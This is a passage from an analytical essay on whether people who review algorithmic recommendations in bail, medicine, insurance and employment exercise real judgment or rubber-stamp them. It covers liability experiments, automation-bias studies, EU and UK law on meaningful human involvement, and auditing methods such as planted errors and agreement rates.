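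McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this pressure. A judge must release or jail a defendant, and she knows things that the tool does not, such as how he answered her questions in court. Jailing a man who would have behaved has a cost *a*, and releasing one who goes on to offend or miss court has a cost *b*. If *p* is the probability that he will do so, the expected cost of release is *pb* and the expected cost of jail is (1 − *p*)*a*. She should therefore release him when

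*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Now suppose the judge pays an extra personal cost *d* if she releases a man whom the tool wanted in jail and he then offends. She will release him only when

*p* ≤ *a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

If a mistaken release is three times as bad as a mistaken detention, *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, and the judge should release anyone whose risk is 25% or lower. If the blame for ignoring the tool adds another 6, her limit falls to 10%. Suppose the tool recommends jailing a man, but the judge, after giving that recommendation its proper weight and hearing a convincing explanation of his missed court dates, puts his risk at 15%. She thinks he should go home, but she jails him because his risk is above her lowered limit. She has assessed the case independently and then deferred, so her private information hasn't changed the outcome.

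The model also allows for a judge to be blamed for jailing someone the tool would have released. This blame is probably weaker in real courts, because nobody finds out that a jailed man would have behaved.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the tool to account for the judge's fear. It could recommend jail less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, so that she has none to defy. Withholding a borderline score loses some information, but it can still improve decisions because she then makes full use of what she knows. These changes would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

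The extra burden is assumed in the model, not measured. It might also be partly psychological, since people may mind a loss more after departing from a default. In that case, protecting judges from blame would not make them entirely free to disagree.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, gives some idea of the legal risk doctors face when they accept or reject an AI system's advice. In its experiment, 2,000 American adults acting as mock jurors each read one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard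 care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. On these results, doctors have little legal reason to reject either kind of recommendation.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked just over 1,300 American adults to read about a radiologist whose patient was suing him for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

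| | No AI used | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The AI's agreement did not clearly help the radiologist, since the differences between the first two columns are small enough to be chance. Participants judged him considerably more harshly when the AI disagreed with him. Those who learned how often the AI was wrong tended to be more lenient.

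A radiologist who knew these results would have good reason to report whatever the program marked. An unnecessary follow-up scan rarely leads to a lawsuit, but overriding a correct mark could lead to a very expensive one. Jurors also never hear about the overrides that spared patients a needless biopsy, because those patients have no reason to sue. The experiments leave out much of a real trial, including expert witnesses and jury deliberation, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. But even an exaggerated fear of juries could change what a doctor does.

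Tools can also change how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible responses to each emergency, and decision support let participants select six, four, two or only one of them. Participants could also reject them all, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those with a single option chose more accurately than everyone else and felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Accuracy and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six options.

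In the simulation's last emergency, every response led to a crash, yet participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one. This resembles a moral crumple zone in which operators blame themselves. A clinic could conclude that its doctors will go on feeling responsible as long as they have some real choice, but they might also blame themselves for harm they could not have prevented. The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and a doctor with a licence to lose might react differently.

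### Duties for buyers and makers

Green would make institutions prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for a given kind of decision. The algorithm's role should be smaller the more discretion the decision requires and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be banned however accurate they become. The agency would then have to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, then practitioners. A court could give its judges old bail files, insert errors in some of the algorithm's scores and count how many errors the judges catch.

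The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the tool. Green models this requirement on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff use the tool.

Green wants everyone to presume that oversight fails until an agency proves otherwise. But while the agency gathers proof, judges keep deciding without the tool, and nobody has required similar proof of them. Green reasonably answers that agencies can pursue other reforms in the meantime, but that won't help people whom a good tool would have kept out of jail this year.

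Proof that oversight works means little if the institution later halves the time allowed for each case. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to deal with the whole system of people, software and organisation, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. American law, for instance, limits the hours of train crews. It also limits people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides a day, a rule that followed press reports that laboratories were rushing the work. When software began picking out the parts of each slide to examine, regulators advised laboratories to count a slide as half a slide if the examiner looked only at those parts, and as one and a half if she then examined the whole slide. A similar limit for doctors who review AI prescriptions would be easy to write and fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator could check it from the clinic's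 records without knowing what any doctor was thinking.

Other proposals concern who is liable. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that current law, including contract terms that limit liability, distances the organisations that create AI products from the harm those products cause, and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly urges British and European lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" people for failures they often cannot control.

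The case for holding the maker responsible is strong where the fault lies in the design, since the maker can correct it for every hospital at once and a doctor may be unable to see it. But a company that had to pay for every missed cancer, and for none of the false alarms, would make its program flag more scans. Doctors would then have more flags to review and, if real jurors judge as the mock jurors did, more reason to accept them.

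### Why a personal duty may still be needed

In the earlier example, a program recommends a blood thinner for a patient because its records don't include his fall. The hospital may have tested the program thoroughly and given its doctors plenty of time, but the patient still isn't protected unless the doctor in the room asks whether he has been injured. Institutional duties apply mostly before a case arrives or after it has gone wrong, so if they were the only duties, the doctor would have less reason to check. Green himself rejects simply removing human oversight.

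A critic could reply that a hospital that had to pay for such mistakes would probably order its doctors to check the algorithm's recommendations and discipline those who didn't. But each doctor would then still have a personal duty to check, owed to an employer who may care more about expensive mistakes than common ones. The reply is even weaker for judges. Judicial independence prevents a court's managers from supervising how a judge weighs the evidence in a case, so if she had no duty of her own, nobody could require her to weigh it.

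Holding institutions responsible doesn't require excusing individuals. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that participants who had a choice saw themselves, the AI and its developer as sharing responsibility. Philosophers mostly deny that software can be responsible for anything, but the law has long divided responsibility between people and organisations. In Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a doctor set it badly and nurses failed to act on signs of poor circulation. The doctor settled the claim against him, but the Illinois Supreme Court still held the hospital liable for its own failure to supervise the patient's care. A court could treat an AI error the same way and ask what each party could have done about it. A doctor who had twenty minutes and never opened the file would bear much of the blame, far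 more than one whose clinic gave her twenty seconds.

A personal duty can also protect professionals from their institutions. If a firm wants an engineer to seal plans she hasn't supervised, she can answer that her licence forbids it, and a doctor can say the same to a clinic that wants 200 approvals an hour. If the duty belonged only to the clinic, the doctor could not refuse on that ground. But the duty is of limited use to her if the clinic can dismiss her for refusing, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill against retaliation.

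## How to tell judgment from rubber-stamping

Courts, regulators and employers have to infer whether a person used their own judgment from things they can observe, such as how long a decision took or how often the person disagrees with the tool. The bail judge's signature does not show how she reached her decision, and after Morgan nobody can normally question her about it. A clinic that demands 200 approvals an hour leaves its doctor 18 seconds for each one, and few people would believe that she was judging every case, but the evidence is seldom that clear.

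### Time and agreement

Timing can show that someone did not assess a case. If a patient's file takes four minutes to read and the doctor signed ten seconds after first opening it, she did not read it. A long time proves much less, because she may have spent twenty minutes reading only the tool's report or talking on the phone. A short time can also mislead, since an experienced radiologist may recognise a broken wrist in a moment.

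Timing also doesn't show whether it was reasonable to skip the file. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, treats this as a trade-off between time spent checking and time lost to errors. In one experiment, AI reviewers checked drafts that might contain one wrong figure. Each lookup took three minutes, a full check took nine lookups, and each missed error wasted ten hours. A full 27-minute check therefore saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 minutes divided by 600). Reviewers that knew the error rate nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that point.

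A doctor who signs quickly because the tool is seldom wrong could defend herself in the same way, but the defence depends on how heavily a mistake counts. If a wrongful month in jail counts as 1,000 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls from 4.5% to 0.045%. The court or clinic that saves the time usually also decides how heavily to count a mistake, although the defendant or patient suffers the harm.

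The rate of agreement is more informative, as long as we know how accurate the tool and the person are. Suppose a tool that answers yes-or-no questions is right in 90% of cases and a person working alone is right in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 720 and both are wrong in 20. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree in all 740 of those cases and disagree in the other 260. In general, if the tool is right with probability *t* and the person with probability *p*, they agree with probability

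*tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*).

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to compare programs that look for errors in scientific papers. Two programs that catch 80% and 91% of the numerical errors will give the same result on about 75% of them by chance alone.

A person who agrees with the tool in 990 of the 1,000 cases is therefore not judging in parallel with it. The tool is right in 100 more cases than she is when she works alone, so their separate answers must differ in at least 100 cases and can agree in at most 900. This holds even if their errors overlap, as they usually do, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone. Someone who works out every case alone could easily agree with the tool 85% of the time.

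A high agreement rate could reflect independent judgment if the person and the program are both accurate. If a doctor and a program are each right about 99.5% of routine refills, they will agree on about 99% of them without consulting each other. Researchers have measured agreement rates in public agencies, but a high rate proves little until someone compares it with the rate expected from each side's accuracy.

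Even then, it does not explain why the person agrees. Imagine three doctors who each override the tool in ten of the 1,000 cases:

- Adams has studied the tool's record, and reads each file only to look for something the tool may have missed, such as a recent fall.
- Baker works out her own answer every time, then gives way to the tool nearly whenever they differ.
- Clark opens a file only when a patient complains.

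Adams and Baker defer, and Clark rubber-stamps, but all three have an agreement rate of 99%.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI that writes and tests software, Ghanem (2026) suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the tool's measured error rate. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That goes a little too far, because Adams could read every file carefully and still find nothing if the tool's mistakes are ones no doctor can see. But her review would then change no decisions, and a hospital that relies on it to catch mistakes ought to know that.

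### Reasons, powers and influence

Written reasons expose a decision-maker who has none, or whose reasons do not fit the case, like the Arkansas software's finding that an amputee had no "foot problems". But a judge can sign a machine's draft, or think up reasons for a result she took from the score, without the written reasons revealing it. Reasons are better evidence of independent judgment when they mention information the tool never had, such as how the defendant answered the judge's questions in court. An employer can also test a doctor by asking her, without warning, about a patient whose treatment she approved that morning. She will struggle to answer if she never read the file.

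Another test is whether the person has the power and competence to decide otherwise. A clerk who cannot change the tool's answer on her screen, or who would lose her job for doing so, isn't exercising judgment however long she looks at it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, quotes a warning that people may rubber-stamp an algorithm's decision because they lack the "time, context or skills" to make their own. Regulators can look for these problems in job descriptions, training records and software before anyone has made a bad decision. But the test cannot identify people who don't use their powers, so it cannot distinguish Clark from Adams, since both have the same powers and training.

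A court may also ask whether the decision would have been the same without the tool, as Judge Horne said it would have been in Loomis. But the tool's influence on the decision is a poor guide to whether the judge exercised judgment. A judge who learns something from a sound score should sometimes decide differently because of it, and one who adopts a recommendation without examining it will often make the order she would have made anyway.

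Nobody can tell in a single case whether a judge exercised independent judgment or rubber-stamped the recommendation, but a court could find out for a large number of cases by withholding the recommendation in a random subset. If judges detained 80% of high-scoring defendants when they saw the score and 30% when they did not, the score would clearly have a strong effect on their decisions, though the comparison would not show whether it was improving them.

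A more revealing test is whether the judge would have decided differently if the tool had recommended the opposite. If her order follows the recommendation whatever the file contains, she is not assessing the case. She can ask herself this, but an outsider can find out only by giving her a wrong recommendation.

### First views and planted errors

If Baker records her own answer before she sees the tool's, her employer can see how often she changes her mind. Her first answers should match the tool's in no more than 900 of the 1,000 cases. If 990 match, she has probably already seen the tool's answers or learned to guess them.

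If their errors were independent, she and the tool would disagree in 260 cases, and the tool would be right in 180 of them. If she always deferred to it, she would be right in 900 cases instead of 800, which is a good reason to defer. Her employer might also find from the record that most of the 80 disagreements in which she was right were of one kind, and could then encourage her to keep to her own judgment in those cases.

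This test provides more information than any other, but it takes time because the doctor has to work out every case herself. If she is rushed, she can type the first answer that occurs to her. The test also does not suit Adams, who looks for exceptions and never forms a complete view of her own. Researchers have run trials on the separate question of whether judging first improves the final decision.

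Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer is checking the recommendations. The employer inserts some wrong ones and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

A hospital that wants to tell Adams from Clark should plant errors that anyone who opened the file would notice, such as a recommendation of a blood thinner for a patient whose notes record a head injury that morning. Adams should catch nearly all of these and Clark almost none. Subtler errors, such as the tool marking a harmless shadow on a scan, test whether a doctor can do the tool's job. Adams defers to the tool because it reads scans better than she does, so she might miss these errors without being at fault. Baker might notice an error and still follow the tool, so the hospital should ask reviewers what they noticed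 as well as what they decided.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, tested experts by planting errors in the AI's outputs. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The false alarms matter because a reviewer who rejected half of all outputs at random would catch about half of the planted errors. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Their opinion of an output was therefore a poor guide to whether they revised their own rating.

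The hospital would also need to plant enough errors. If one miss does not make another more likely, a doctor who catches 44% of them on average has about a one in 18 chance of missing the first five, and about a one in 100,000 chance of missing twenty in a row. The hospital would have reason to keep testing Clark after five straight misses and to confront her after twenty.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the tool's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors she misses. Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the program's own, which later biopsies reveal. Her ratio is three, so the planted errors make her look much better at catching the program's errors than she is. Ghanem devised the ratio mainly for AI systems that check each other's work, but argues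 that people's errors also become correlated with the machine's when they see its verdict first.

Reviewers who expect to be tested with false recommendations will probably check more carefully. That is useful if the testing never stops, but a single announced test will make them look more careful than they usually are. Somebody must also withdraw each false recommendation before it hurts anyone. A court could hardly plant one in a live bail hearing, so it would have to use files from closed cases.

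The largest limitation is that planted errors measure a reviewer's habits, which don't establish how she handled a particular case. A man in jail wants to know whether the judge considered his case, and Clark may have read his file carefully even if she usually doesn't. Courts and regulators usually have to decide about particular people with much less evidence than a hospital could collect.

### Meaningful human involvement

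In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule simply by having an employee click "approve".

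Some lawyers expected this to work. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview first published in 2019, observed that systems that supplement human judgment appear to escape the prohibition, and predicted that Article 22 would rarely be used, like the "dead letter" it replaced.

Regulators read the word more strictly. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, have a real influence on the decision, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

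Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated. This is a sensible use of agreement rates, since a high rate does not prove rubber-stamping but does mean that the organisation must produce better evidence of judgment. Clark could produce no such evidence. Adams might pass, because she could describe what she looks for in each file. A doctor who had studied the tool closely but opened no files would probably fail, so on this point the guidance is closer to the strict view than to the moderate claim.

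The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A Dutch government letter published by the country's senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) notes that this applies even though a human makes the final decision.

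The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The EU court relied on that pattern, so it did not need to know whether anyone at the bank had read the woman's application. It also worried about a gap in protection if the bank's refusal counted as the only decision, because she would then have had to ask the bank to explain a score that only SCHUFA understood. Loomis had a similar problem with COMPAS, which the Wisconsin court did not resolve.

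SCHUFA makes it harder to use software to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies may do this without specific legislation if they first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and if officials then assess each selected person with "meaningful human intervention". This advice is consistent with SCHUFA only if the software's flag does not largely determine the officials' conclusions. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) later announced the regulator's practical guidance on human intervention.

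### Who has to prove it

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's permanent deactivation of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two members had to agree before it dismissed anyone. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic on the evidence, because Uber had not shown what they actually did or what qualifications they had, and nobody had talked to the drivers about the accusations.

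Uber lost because it had to prove that its employees had exercised judgment. In Cojocaru, the Supreme Court of Canada presumed that the judge had done his job, and the losing side failed to show otherwise. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. If that is right, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. It makes sense to put that burden on a company, which holds all the records of its own reviews and can start keeping better ones. Judges at least hear most cases in public, and their decisions can be appealed.

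The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, the deactivations counted as automated because there was no human intervention at all. If the Dutch regulator has its facts right, this is an easier case than a symbolic review. Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Greek news site Newsbeast adds that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations.

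A company can comply with the EU's AI Act and still break Article 22. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the AI Act's human oversight is structurally different from having a person take part in a decision. The doctors who would check a tenth of Utah's refills, for instance, could correct the software but would have no part in most of its decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* makes the related point that staff may keep approving everything even after their employer warns them about automation bias, as the Act encourages.

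### The UK's new test

The UK has written the regulators' idea into law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, applies the same definition to police and other law-enforcement bodies.

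The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in force since February 5, 2026. Organisations may now usually let software decide, if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Rubber-stamping is therefore not always unlawful in itself, but an organisation that treats a rubber-stamped decision as human will deny people safeguards they are entitled to.

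Parliament did not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats it as critical that a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Taken alone, this would test only what the person can do, as California's AB 1979 does, and Clark would pass. But the ICO also says involvement must be active and not a rubber stamp, and Clark would fail that requirement if anyone could prove what she does.

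Human involvement can also vary between cases in one system. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers software that passes its uncertain predictions to a person and lets the confident ones through. The person may judge the uncertain cases but rubber-stamp all the others. An organisation could then cite the careful reviews as evidence of meaningful involvement, although most people never got one. It would be fairer to apply the test to each decision, as the wording of the Act suggests.

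Many organisations already seem to lack adequate human oversight. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers use automated recruitment tools and found that employers often rely solely on these tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

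The ICO published draft guidance on March 31, 2026 and must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave 2027 as the earliest likely date for the code to take effect. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

### Insurance denials

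The clearest evidence about how long reviewers spend on each decision comes from American health insurance. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in bulk. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover the treatment. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took about ten seconds.

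The doctors could have reviewed a few denials carefully despite the low average, but not many. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took them about 100 hours in total. Four minutes on each would have taken 20,000 hours.

Cigna answered that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, that it matches codes without using AI, and that it runs after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. But a patient may still have to pay the bill. The company's best argument is that a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgment. That may be true of a mistyped code, but then the doctor's signature only gives the impression that a doctor considered the claim.

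Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go forward, partly because the insurance plans provided for a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary.

In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict, which uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end payments early for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth replies that the tool does not make coverage decisions. It says the estimates are a guide to the care a patient may need, and that it bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

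The families also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. This is weak evidence, since by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the people who appeal probably have unusually strong cases. We can't tell from these appeals how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

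A more damaging report, by the health news outlet STAT, found that in 2023 managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. An outsider can learn almost nothing about what the staff thought from a high rate of agreement under such a target. But the target itself is good evidence that they had little power to decide otherwise, whatever authority their job descriptions gave them.

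In February 2025 the judge allowed the families' contract claims to proceed and dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law displaced them. The surviving claims rest partly on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The Cigna claims also rest partly on a promise of human judgment, and neither ruling settled whether the insurer had kept its promise.

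California put a similar promise into law with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or change care for being medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still let software approve care by itself, which is reasonable because patients need little protection from an approval.

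SB 1120 is more specific than most laws on human review because it lists what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who never opened the file cannot have considered the patient's history, so a timing log like Cigna's would be strong evidence of a violation. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI would not help, since the law covers any algorithm or other software tool used for such reviews. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opened each file for thirty seconds would be much harder to catch.

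State insurance rules also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to plans that employers fund themselves. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's own circumstances, so an algorithm's prediction cannot be the only ground for ending care. California regulators can inspect insurers' tools for compliance with SB 1120. In the same visit, they could ask for the timing logs, the override rates and any targets that managers had set for agreeing with the software.

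## Whether people can judge independently after seeing a recommendation

A doctor who has seen her software's recommendation can find it hard to judge the case for herself, even if she has the patient's file, enough time to read it and full power to override the software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected written cautions to help judges with the same problem. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested those cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*.

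### A test of the Loomis cautions

The researchers tested 878 Americans with jury experience on fifty past cases. Participants estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail, first on their own and then with a machine's prediction. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could check whether the cautions improved decisions.

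The cautions changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. An estimate can easily change without changing the decision. For example, someone who detains every defendant above a 40% risk will still detain one whose estimated risk she lowers from 60% to 50% after reading about the tool's critics.

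Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment. Putting the cautions in plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did telling participants how inaccurate machine predictions are. The cautions also left bail decisions unchanged when participants saw the prediction before deciding anything, and when more of the cases involved violent crime. Giving participants feedback and paying them for accuracy had a small effect that could have been due to chance. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings as well, participants followed the advice less, particularly when it was more accurate.

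This broadly supports the Harvard Law Review comment's prediction that the cautions would not produce the right kind of scepticism. But the advice may have had little influence to begin with, in which case a warning about it could not change many decisions. In a bail experiment that Engel and Grgić-Hlača ran with Krishna Gummadi in 2019, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice, according to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on AI and judges. *Machine assisted decision making* notes that COMPAS is right in only slightly more than 65% of cases, so participants also had some reason to keep their own predictions.

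Jurors are reasonable substitutes for judges in testing whether the cautions tell an intelligent reader anything useful, because most judges have no more statistical training than they do. Jurors are a poorer guide to how judges would act after reading the cautions, because a judge has seen hundreds of defendants, may have had training that encourages her to use the tool, and has to explain her order in public. The experiment also left out the defence lawyer, who in a real hearing could use the cautions to argue that the defendant's score deserves little weight.

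### How risk scores change the weight of other facts

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan randomly gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a written case and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information.

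The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one. The researchers tentatively suggest that poverty can make a person seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and that judges who were thinking about risk may have given more weight to the chance of another crime.

These judges weren't deferring, since the same information pushed them in opposite directions. But the score seems to have changed how they interpreted the other facts, which is a subtler problem than the one Loomis addressed. A judge could truthfully list the defendant's unemployment as an independent reason for prison, without realising that she would have counted it in his favour had she not seen a score. Each judge made only one decision, on one written case, so the evidence can't show how often this happens. A 2021 experiment by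 Ben Green and Yiling Chen suggests a similar effect. Government Technology reports that seeing a tool's predictions changed how participants weighed public safety against disrupting the lives of people who haven't been convicted.

An earlier experiment by the same pair measured how much people rely on a score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online workers to estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that a defendant would commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants. About 300 of them also saw the prediction of a tool that the researchers had built to resemble those in American courts. The score for each answer was

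1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if he didn't. A worker who put the risk at 30% for a man who stayed out of trouble scored 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

People without the tool averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the tool alone 0.807. Seeing the predictions therefore helped, but participants gained only about three-fifths of what they would have gained by copying them. To measure the tool's influence on each defendant's estimate, Green and Chen compared the two groups:

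influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *c* is the average estimate of people without the tool, *t* that of people with it, and *r* the tool's own prediction. If people without the tool say 30%, the tool says 50% and people with it say 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The actual average was 0.61, so participants gave the tool somewhat more weight than their own view.

When the tool's prediction was higher than the unaided estimate, it influenced people more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). There was no such gap when the prediction was lower. People who treat a score as "one factor among others", as courts advise, may therefore give it more weight for some defendants than for others.

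Participants could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a judge's own account. They were much worse at judging accuracy, both their own and the tool's. The more confident they were, the less accurate they tended to be, and their opinion of the tool's accuracy was unrelated to how well it had done on their cases. Twenty-five cases may be too few to judge a tool, but a busy judge who seldom learns what happened to the people she released may be no better informed.

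### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The table shows how often radiologists gave the right rating. The last column is an estimate for the 40 later images, obtained by weighting the other two columns by 28 and 12.

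| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Somebody who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. On this estimate, all but the most experienced group did worse than that, because they departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions and seldom corrected the wrong ones. Their problem was more poor judgment about when to disagree with the machine than a failure to disagree at all.

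The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading. The gap between the columns therefore includes both the harm from bad advice and the help from good advice, so it overstates the harm.

A smaller experiment from 2026 did include unaided reading. It tested a different kind of error and found that readers can be misled when the AI misses a cancer and recommends nothing. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. There were 14 such cases, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), so a typical reader found about ten of those cancers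 alone and five or six with AI.

Experience gave much better protection in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which wrongly indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers found nothing abnormal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced ones stayed at 19. A specialist can look at the marked artery and see that it is normal, but a suggested rating for a whole breast doesn't give her anything as specific to check.

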